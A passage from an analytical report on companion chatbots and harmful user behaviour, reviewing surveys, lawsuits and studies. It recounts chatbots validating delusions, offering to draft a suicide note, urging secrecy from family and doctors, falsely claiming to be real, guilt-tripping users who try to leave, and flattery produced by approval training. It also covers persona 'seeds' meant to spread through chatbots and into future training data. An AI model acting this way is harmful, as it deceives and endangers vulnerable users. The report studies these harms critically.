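# Whether companion chatbots can encourage unusual or harmful user behaviour

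## What companion chatbots are and what it means to encourage an act

A companion chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, can meet some of a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, which are called companion apps. Replika and Character.AI, for example, offer friends, romantic partners and fictional characters to talk to. OpenAI and Google sell ChatGPT and Gemini as general-purpose chatbots for tasks such as writing, searching and coding, but some people also use them as companions and talk to them about personal matters such as their marriages.

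Over the past few years, some people who talked with chatbots at length have gone on to harm themselves, attack others, stop medication, cut off their families or take up strange rituals. By April 2026, leading AI companies faced many lawsuits from families who allege that a chatbot was a substantial factor in a death, according to *AB 1988* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It is hard to tell whether chatbots contribute to such acts, partly because people who debate the question mean different things by "companion" and "encourage".

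### How a program comes to feel like a friend

Nearly all of these chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. Engineers first break the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model receives an incomplete passage and predicts the next token. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections so that its next prediction will be slightly better.

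The finished model does nothing between messages. When a user sends one, the model uses the same kind of prediction to write a reply. It takes in the conversation so far, assigns a probability to each token that might come next, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until it predicts that the reply is over. If a user types that her dog died this morning, the reply will probably open with condolences, because people usually respond that way in the text the model learned from.

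Much of what makes a chatbot feel like company comes from additions to this basic procedure. One is a persona, a character with a name and manner that the chatbot keeps up in conversation. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Character.AI users can pick bots that other people have made, including mentors, therapists and romantic partners, or write their own by specifying a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour. The service adds that description to the text before the conversation, so the likely next words become the words this character would use. General-purpose chatbots also have personas, usually blander ones, which users can change. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey of Americans who use chatbots for social or personal purposes, 19%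 had given their chatbot a name and 16% had customised its personality.

Persistent memory carries facts about the user from one conversation into later ones. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so the service saves notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. If a user mentions a job interview on Monday, the chatbot may ask about it on Thursday. Memory can also include what the system has inferred about the user. A draft definition in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, covers "analysis from prior conversations", which would include such inferences.

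Then there is training on human approval. After the first round of training, companies have people rate the model's replies and adjust the model towards the replies that the raters preferred. This makes it more useful and more pleasant to talk to. It also tends to produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user beyond what the facts support. Users do notice: 35% of those in the Elon survey said that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. (The California draft defined the word more narrowly, as validation whose main purpose or effect is to keep people engaged. On the plain meaning, flattery that earns the company nothing is still sycophancy.)

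*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the long-standing finding that people read understanding and empathy into a program on little evidence. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that prompted it. The paper proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the version that modern chatbots produce. Just as people see faces in clouds, they perceive a mind behind coherent, responsive and emotionally expressive sentences, because until recently only minds produced them. Knowing that the chatbot is a program may not stop this impression, so a disclaimer at the top of the screen does not determine how a user will feel about the chatbot after three months of talking to it.

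### Why the legal definition reaches ChatGPT

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance and similar work. It also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

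Because the definition uses the word "capable", it covers chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of how the company markets them. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's commentary, write that the definition probably captures some general-purpose chatbots, since a chatbot that can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user asks it to may fall within scope even if nobody designed it for companionship. Legislative staff became firmer on this point over time. The California Legislature's *SB 243* analysis of 2025 contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with platforms that their makers explicitly market as companions. By April 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models "can also be companion chatbots", since many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, can recall earlier chats and can be highly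 sycophantic.

When California enacted a stricter child-safety statute in September 2026, it kept the same definition. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release on the bill, says the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025. It attributes his death to ChatGPT, an allegation also made in a lawsuit. The name suggests that the law was meant to cover ChatGPT.

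The California Broadband & Video Association, a trade group, has called California's definition too broad and would prefer New York's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that New York's law, unlike California's, refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history and to start exchanges unprompted. The Forum also expects companies to struggle with judgement calls, such as when repeated exchanges amount to a "sustained" relationship. These are fair complaints from companies that have to comply, but the broad definition describes how people behave better than a narrow one would. In the Elon survey, 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Gemini, compared with 8% for Character.AI, so a definition limited to companion apps would probably miss most of the relevant conversations.

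### How many people use companions

The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% said they had used AI as a companion, and 68% said they had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). A survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life found that a similar share, more than a third, had an AI companion (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Most of those with a companion said they found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives.

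People can use AI companions and still have friends. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries young people most often rated their AI companionship as middling. Those who used AI as a friend, however, reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that their data cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

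In the Elon survey of May 2026, 27% of American adult internet users had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was to amuse or entertain themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. Within the group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. Some 31% of the group, or about 8% of adult internet users, considered their chatbot a friend. These smaller shares still represent millions of people, but it would be misleading to conclude from the survey that a quarter of Americans have an AI companion.

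The study by Zhang and colleagues shows most clearly how much the wording matters. It measured companionship use among 1,131 adult users of Character.AI in three ways. When asked to pick their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When asked to describe the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. This last test is easy to meet, since these users shared about twenty sessions each and a single romantic story would count. Even so, people clearly under-report companionship when a survey makes them choose one purpose.

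Figures for teenagers vary in the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Minnesota report that puts use at roughly half, with 11% using one daily. The daily figure is more relevant to the long, intense relationships described in the lawsuits, although some daily users may spend only five minutes a day with a companion.

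### Four grades of encouragement

Encouraging someone can mean anything from mild approval to strong pressure. For example, a hypothetical user, Marta, has a harmless plan to wear only yellow for a year.

Agreeing is the mildest form of encouragement. Marta announces the plan and the chatbot replies that it sounds wonderful. The idea and all the work are hers, and the chatbot has contributed only approval. If it had let the plan pass without comment, it would not have encouraged it, though its silence might be open to other criticism.

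A chatbot assists when it gives the user the means to carry out a plan, for example by listing shops that stock yellow coats or working out how many shirts Marta needs for a week. It can do this without praising the plan, or even after voicing doubts about it, so agreement and assistance need separate names. Help should count only if the user has disclosed the plan. Otherwise, any answer to a question about yellow trousers would qualify.

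A chatbot proposes an act when it raises the idea first. For example, Marta complains that her days all look alike, and the chatbot suggests that she wear yellow for a year, though she had not mentioned clothes.

Urging adds pressure. Marta has second thoughts and wonders whether yellow socks might be enough. The chatbot replies that she will regret backing out, that her friends laugh because they don't understand her, and that she should start tomorrow.

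The grades of encouragement describe the text a chatbot produces, whether or not the chatbot wants anything. They don't measure danger, since merely assisting with a dangerous plan may do far more damage than any amount of urging towards a harmless one. One conversation can also contain several grades. For example, a chatbot might propose a plan on Monday and, once the user has taken it up, spend the rest of the week agreeing with them.

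Role-play makes it harder to judge whether a chatbot has encouraged an act. Risky or dark role-play appeared in 30.7% of the chat sessions that users donated to Zhang and colleagues. When a chatbot urges a knight to storm a castle, it is addressing a character, and the user may respond only by continuing the story. Graders have to decide whether the chatbot is still addressing the character or has started addressing the user.

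### What was said, what changed, and what would have happened anyway

Suppose Marta goes through with her yellow year and her sister blames the chatbot. The sister needs to know what the chatbot said, whether its words changed what Marta did, and whether Marta would have done it anyway. A complete chat log can show only the first of these.

A chatbot's words can change when or how a user does something even if she would have done it anyway. Suppose Marta had already dyed half her wardrobe yellow before she opened the app. The chatbot's list of shops may well have changed what she did on Saturday, when she bought the coat, but she would have been dressed in yellow by the end of the month without it. If instead she had never thought of wearing yellow before the chatbot proposed it, and nobody else was likely to suggest it, the whole year might have depended on that one reply.

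Each question needs different evidence. To learn whether a chatbot's words change behaviour, researchers can give different replies to similar people and compare what they do next. Nobody can observe what a particular person would have done without the chatbot. The closest substitute is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population regardless of the suspected cause. If people like Marta often take to a single colour without using a chatbot, her sister's case is weaker.

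Chat logs can also mislead about a chatbot's influence, since one user may ignore repeated urging while a neutral remark prompts another to do something new. Self-reports help only a little. 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, reported a Korean survey of 1,110 Generation Z job-seekers, 70% of whom had confided in generative AI. Of those, 76% said they had acted on its advice. This suggests that the advice has some influence, although people may credit a chatbot with a decision they had already made. The survey also doesn't show what they would have done without the advice. When asked where they turned first with a worry, 31% of the job-seekers named friends and 26% named generative AI, so many of them had another adviser who might have told them the same thing.

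### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

Behaviour is unusual when people around the user don't commonly do it. It is harmful when it damages the health, safety, finances or close relationships of the user or someone else. Plenty of harmful behaviour is common, such as losing sleep night after night to a screen. Marta's yellow year is unusual but hurts nobody. Only a minority of the chatbot users in the Elon survey had named their chatbot, and fewer still had used one for romantic chat, but neither is harmful in itself.

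Whether an act is unusual also depends on the setting. Rising before dawn to pray is routine in a monastery but would surprise most flatmates. If a user takes up a private ritual after weeks of talking with a chatbot, a spouse may find it baffling and even frightening, yet it may do the user no harm. It becomes harmful if, for example, it replaces medication or uses up the couple's savings.

Unusual behaviour should be distinguished from harmful behaviour. Counting every odd belief or ceremony as harm exaggerates what chatbots do to people. Looking only for odd behaviour also misses some harm, such as when a user quietly stops taking a prescribed tablet after a reassuring conversation but otherwise carries on as before.

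## What people have done after talking with chatbots

Eight cases come up repeatedly in the debate about chatbots and harm, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. In one, a British judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and drew on the chat log. In most of the rest, the public knows mainly what relatives allege in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The relatives' lawyers write the complaint and choose which messages to quote. Those messages may be genuine, but a few lines picked from months of conversation may not represent the whole. The chatbot company usually stores the full log, while relatives may have only what they find on a phone or in an account.

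In some other well-known cases, attackers used chatbots to look up facts. Answering a factual question counts as encouragement only if the user has disclosed a plan.

| Person and act | Chatbot | Encouragement | Who has the messages | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail went armed to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen (2021) | Replika | Agreed with the plan, but also told him that his purpose was to live | Prosecutors, who read some out in court | Court findings |
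| Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself (2025) | ChatGPT | Allegedly agreed with his delusions about her | OpenAI; the press has quoted some | Police statement on the deaths; untested complaint on the chatbot's role |
| Jonathan Gavalas allegedly attempted a mass-casualty attack and later died by suicide (2025) | Gemini | Allegedly drew him into a covert mission, which would be proposing | Google; his father's complaint describes them | Untested complaint |
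| A Belgian man died by suicide (2023) | A character on Chai | Agreed with his idea of sacrificing himself and apparently urged it | His widow, who gave them to the press | Chat log, as the press reported it |
| Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide (2024) | Character.AI | Urged him to "come home", which is ambiguous | His mother has some of the last messages | Screenshots, his mother's testimony and an untested complaint |
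| Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide (2025) | ChatGPT | Allegedly assisted him and urged secrecy | OpenAI; his parents quote some | Untested complaint |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, set out to meet a chatbot and had a fatal fall (2025) | Meta's "Big sis Billie" | Proposed a visit and repeated the invitation | Reuters reported on transcripts | Transcripts and his family's account |
| Bowen Wan, 31, allegedly stopped her epilepsy medication and died (2026) | ChatGPT | Allegedly agreed, assisted and advised secrecy | Her parents' side; the press has described them | Medical examiner on the cause of death; untested complaint on the chatbot's role |

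### Violence

Early on Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, armed and wearing a metal mask in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. For about three weeks before his arrest, he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) dates the plan to well before Chail joined the app on 2 December, so Sarai did not propose the attack. Earlier that year Chail had applied for police and military jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and in November he bought his weapon. The judge concluded that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen before he became psychotic.

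The chatbot, Sarai, agreed with Chail's plan. The prosecutor read some of their messages out in court. In one, Gizmodo reported, Chail said he was an assassin and the chatbot replied that it was impressed. When he named his target about a week before his arrest, the reply began "That's very wise", according to Fortune (2023). On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day. If the chatbot changed anything about the attack, it may well have been the date, although Chail had been interested in the royal family's Christmas since September.

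The same chatbot also discouraged him. On 11 December, after he wrote that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, Chail told police that he had remembered these words while hiding in the castle grounds and had given himself up because of them. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. This is the clearest court finding in these eight cases on how a chatbot's words affected someone's conduct.

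Chail believed that he would join the chatbot, Sarai, after death, and he told a psychiatrist that this was quite a big motivating factor. On Christmas Eve, when he said he would die the next day, Sarai replied that it would never let that happen but agreed that death would unite them. In describing Chail's state of mind, the judge gave weight to this belief, his sense of purpose and his identification with a villain from *Star Wars*.

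Of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence, two thought that Chail was psychotic at the time. The third, whom the prosecution had instructed, disagreed and thought Chail could still tell that he was talking to an AI. But the third also thought that the supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions, and one of the other two thought that his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The judge found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day but could not say exactly when this began. He put the earliest date at around September, so the illness may have begun before Chail started using the app. He imposed nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital. He had to decide how far Chail was to blame, and he made no finding on whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Replika.

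The two other cases of violence are much less well documented. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 at the house they shared in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Press reports describe messages in which the chatbot affirmed his fear that she had put drugs in his car's air vents, and interpreted a restaurant receipt as containing symbols that linked her to a demon.

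In these messages, the chatbot agrees with a belief but does not endorse a killing, whereas the four grades of encouragement concern plans. The distinction may matter little in practice, because a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him has a reason to attack her, and a chatbot that confirms the poisoning strengthens that reason without mentioning violence. But it does affect what investigators should look for in the log, because a search for messages that approve of violence could find none even if the chatbot had contributed a good deal to the killing.

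Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges in a lawsuit that these conversations convinced Gavalas he was carrying out a covert plan to free a sentient AI wife while federal agents pursued him, and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. No court has yet tested these claims. Chail had his plan before he started using a chatbot, but Gavalas's father says his son's plan grew out of the conversations. If the full log supports this, the case would be much stronger evidence than Chail's that a chatbot can start someone on a course of violence.

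### Self-harm

In March 2023 newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking to a character called Eliza on Chai, a companion app. He was extremely anxious about climate change and had come to believe that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. His widow gave the chat log to the press. According to the reports, the chatbot encouraged this belief, asked him why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and told him they would live together in paradise.

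His widow thinks he would still be alive without those conversations. She knew him and had read the messages, so her opinion deserves some weight. But the log isn't enough to confirm it. He was either already in great distress when the six weeks began or became so during them, and nobody can find out what would have happened without the app.

The last messages between Sewell Setzer and a Character.AI chatbot are harder to interpret. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had become attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother testified to the US Senate that the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play, presented itself as his romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (Garcia, 2025). She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to someone who could help.

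On the last night of his life, Setzer asked the chatbot what it would say if he told it he could come home right now. It answered "[P]lease do, my sweet king", according to the complaint quoted in TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. He died moments later, according to the legal filings. FOX 13 News' *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* cites screenshots of the exchanges for a similar plea to come home as soon as possible.

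Few people dispute that the chatbot urged Garcia's son to "come home", but neither message mentions death. In a romance between two characters, the phrase can be meant literally, and a reader who saw only the last few lines might find them harmless. Garcia understands them as an invitation to die, because her son had already told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. A friend who knew about those thoughts would have had good reason to ask what he meant by "home". The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury will decide between these readings.

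Adam Raine's parents make more direct allegations. Their son died in April 2025, aged 16, after talking to ChatGPT for about seven months. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports their allegation that the chatbot had advised him on how to end his life. The complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI*, treats ChatGPT as a defective product and accuses OpenAI of failing to warn its users. Daily Journal describes an exchange from the complaint in which Raine wrote, five days before his death, that he didn't want his parents to blame themselves. The chatbot allegedly replied that he did not owe them survival, and then offered to draft a suicide note.

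That offer would count as assistance, and Raine had disclosed what it was for. His parents also allege that ChatGPT urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since the chatbot could have sent those referrals and the messages his parents quote over the seven months the log covers. Only the full log would show which of them he was answering, ignoring or arguing with near the end.

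Most of the people in these cases are dead and can't explain what a message meant to them, but Michael Lines survived his attempt. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as telling him that day that he had made his choice and that this was his "moment to step out, to detach". If the quotation is accurate, it is a clear case of urging. Lines can also tell a court first-hand how he understood the message, although he has an interest in the outcome and is recalling a day of crisis.

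The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven cases against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Some of the plaintiffs are survivors who allege that ChatGPT caused delusions that led to involuntary hospitalisation, professional embarrassment and debt. Harm of this kind attracts less attention than a death, and relatives or lawyers may never hear of most of it.

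### A journey and a prescription

The clearest example of a chatbot proposing an act is the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey with cognitive impairments. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. The chatbot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025). His family tried to talk him out of going, but he hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train and fell on the way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March 2025 and his death to three days later.

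It is hard to see how Wongbandue would have made this journey without the chatbot, since nobody else had any reason to suggest that he visit a woman who did not exist. In that respect, the case for the chatbot's influence is stronger here than in any of the suicides. But the visit it suggested was not dangerous in itself, and a healthier man might have caught the train, found no such apartment and come home embarrassed. His daughter Julie told Reuters that she could understand a bot trying to hold a user's attention, "but for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane." The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* also quotes this remark.

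Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). She had epilepsy, and she asked the chatbot about lowering her medication dose because she felt the drug slowed her thinking. She died in February 2026. Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to the family's law firm, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

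Her parents sued OpenAI that October. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her medication, which they describe as practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also allege that it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). The idea of taking less seems to have been hers, so the allegation is that ChatGPT agreed with it and helped her carry it out.

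Many patients dislike their medication's side effects, and some stop taking it without consulting anyone. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine as prescribed. Both facts make it harder to say what would have happened without ChatGPT. The alleged advice about secrecy is therefore important, because a neurologist who learned of the plan would probably have objected and might have offered her a different drug. If the chatbot did persuade her to keep quiet, it removed the most likely obstacle to a plan she had thought of herself. The Raines' allegation that ChatGPT urged their son to keep his thoughts from them is important for the same reason.

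### Preserving and spreading a persona

Some users have taken up behaviour that is odd but not obviously harmful. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest description. It is based on hundreds of user accounts, mostly on Reddit, belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being inside a chatbot. The post reports 115 cases recorded by hand and gives a guess of between about 2,000 and tens of thousands for the true number.

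In a typical account, a user reports that an entity has emerged in ChatGPT, names it and introduces it to others online. The two then post as a pair, which they call a dyad, and sign off with a title and a string of symbols. The user stops posting about earlier interests. By the summer of 2025, some people were posting only text that the chatbot had written. Others copied and pasted messages between two chatbots so that the personas could converse.

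Many of these users work to keep their persona in existence by writing a file, which they call a spore, that records its name, manner and history. Pasting the file into a new conversation produces much the same character, even on another company's model, because a persona is largely a description in the model's input. Restoring a persona this way can feel to the user like rescuing a friend. One commenter on the post said that a short string of symbols had restored the same persona on several companies' models.

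A seed is a short text that users publish so that other people's chatbots will take on a similar persona. The writer tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Users have also set up websites and forums for a loose quasi-religion called Spiralism, whose texts are mostly about consciousness and recursion. Some of these users say openly that they hope to get the texts into future models' training data.

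The writer argues that the personas direct these projects, since many of the users had shown no earlier interest in anything similar. But in the few transcripts the writer found, the user had often begun by pasting in a seed, which amounts to asking for the persona. The Reddit posts show what a user and chatbot produced together, but seldom who suggested it. Without more logs, the claim that chatbots proposed the projects is plausible for some users but unproven for most.

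A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that these users are misguided altruists. If people sincerely believe that a conscious being is in trouble, it is natural for them to post strange messages on its behalf, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. The writer replied that many of them also seemed to be acting out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had created and reinforced. The two explanations are compatible. Kindness may explain why people help a being they think is conscious, but not why they think it is conscious. A chatbot that keeps affirming its own awakening is an obvious source of that belief.

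It is unclear how much harm this does. The post describes many cases as benign and psychosis as the exception, yet it classes most of the personas as parasitic, chiefly because they reinforce false beliefs. Not every false belief is harmful, so a stricter definition would probably include fewer of them. Some users clearly suffer. One commenter, who had set out to study the phenomenon, described an altered state that lasted from April to late June 2025, with grandiose delusions and very little appetite. Another reader replied that this was textbook mania and urged the commenter to see a psychologist. The commenter had also been losing sleep because of work, and lack of sleep can trigger mania on its own.

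The timing suggests that the product had some influence. The writer found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April, just after an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind most of the cases. Activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew that model. But internet crazes also rise and fall within months, and people who saw others announcing an awakening may have sought one themselves.

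Attachment to a persona also takes gentler forms. According to the post, the relationships often became romantic. Some users have held symbolic weddings with their companion chatbots.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users grieved as they would for a friend or lover, and their protests brought it back within days. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. The LessWrong post credits the model with inspiring the August campaign and suggests that its success may have been luck. Most of the facts fit a more ordinary explanation, that customers had lost something they loved and complained to the company that took it away. Television viewers do the same when a network cancels a favourite series, and nobody thinks the series encouraged them. But a chatbot, unlike a series, can discuss its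 own withdrawal with each user, so the comparison would fail if there were logs of GPT-4o asking users to protest.

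## The view that product design leads people into harm

Bereaved parents and their lawyers blame deaths like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine on the way companies build and sell chatbots. Many American state officials agree. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker a month later. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer lobby, and Common Sense Media, which rates products for families, make much the same argument.

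People who hold this view argue that companies profit when users spend longer with a chatbot, so they give it features that keep people talking, such as warmth, flattery, claims to have feelings and a memory for personal details. In their account, users come to trust the chatbot and confide in it, and if one of them mentions a dangerous plan, the same features lead it to approve. They think companies could have foreseen the harm and put growth first, though few think companies want anyone to get hurt.

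### What a company gains from a long conversation

In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) argues that companies have an incentive to maximise how many users they have, how long those users spend and how much sensitive information they divulge. He puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. Kentucky's lawsuit cites more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month, or roughly 100 minutes per user per month. The 93-minute average can therefore hardly apply to all users, and presumably describes people who open the app every day.

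Character.AI also probably did not make money from heavy use. A subscription costs $9.99 a month, so heavy users pay no more than occasional ones but cost the company far more in computing. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing press reports of the chief executive's declaration, puts its computing bill at $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million.

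A company can want long conversations even when it loses money on them, because attached users are less likely to cancel. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, presumably because of its audience, since the company has always struggled to make a profit. In mid-2025 it began showing advertisements, which tied its income more closely to the time users spend. The incentive to prolong conversations therefore has as much to do with growth and loyalty as with profit from each extra minute.

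### Warmth, memory and claims to be real

Companies advertise the features that critics complain about. Claypool quotes Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive", and Replika's promise to be "Always on your side", which is close to promising sycophancy. Character.AI includes expanded memory in its paid subscription. It displays disclaimers that its characters are not real, but Common Sense Media found that the characters sometimes claim to be real.

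Some companies have also written rules about how affectionate a chatbot may be. According to the Louisiana Attorney General, internal documents show that Meta authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight.

There is good evidence that people confide in these products. In a Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers, about a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. But most remained sceptical of the technology, and only 10% found these conversations more satisfying than those with real friends.

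Claypool cites a Harvard Business School case study in which Replika's internal research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, emotional trauma, divorce or the loss of a job. Replika considered becoming a mental health app and decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, worried about "catering to people on the edge", who might come to the app and then harm themselves. Turning down the mental health business could count as caution, but the company knew of the risk and went on serving many of the same people as a companion app.

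### Apps that plead with users to stay

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether companion apps discourage users from leaving. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since a user can just close the window. The share of conversations containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three collections, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

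The researchers then held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two researchers sorted the replies by tactic, including guilt, hints of something worth staying for, and role-played physical restraint.

On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one of these tactics. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used them. (The average leaves Flourish out. With it, the figure would be 31%.)

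The most common tactic was to make users feel that they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Not everyone would call this manipulation, since a host might say the same to a guest. Without this tactic, the rate on the five apps falls to about a quarter. The test also doesn't show whether a company planned the replies. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, for example, and a clingy character may be following its description. Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to.

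To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,178 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built for the experiment. They excluded 17 who failed a comprehension question, leaving 1,161 to analyse. After the chat, each participant had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

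| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good wishes (the comparison group) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that she had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that she had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
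| A plea not to leave her | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics increased engagement, by up to fourteenfold according to the paper's summary. That multiple is large because the comparison group, who received good wishes, hardly stayed at all. The most effective tactic kept people a little over 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained why people stayed when Jessie hinted that it had more to say, and anger led people to write more in reply to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person offered to return "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm.

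The participants were paid and were talking to the chatbot for the first time. People who have confided in a companion for months may find it harder to leave. In a further experiment, however, the same tactics made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app, so a company that presses users too hard to stay may lose them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A company can produce a flattering chatbot unintentionally. In the usual method of training on human approval, a rater picks the better of two replies to the same message. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much raters would like a reply. The engineers then repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

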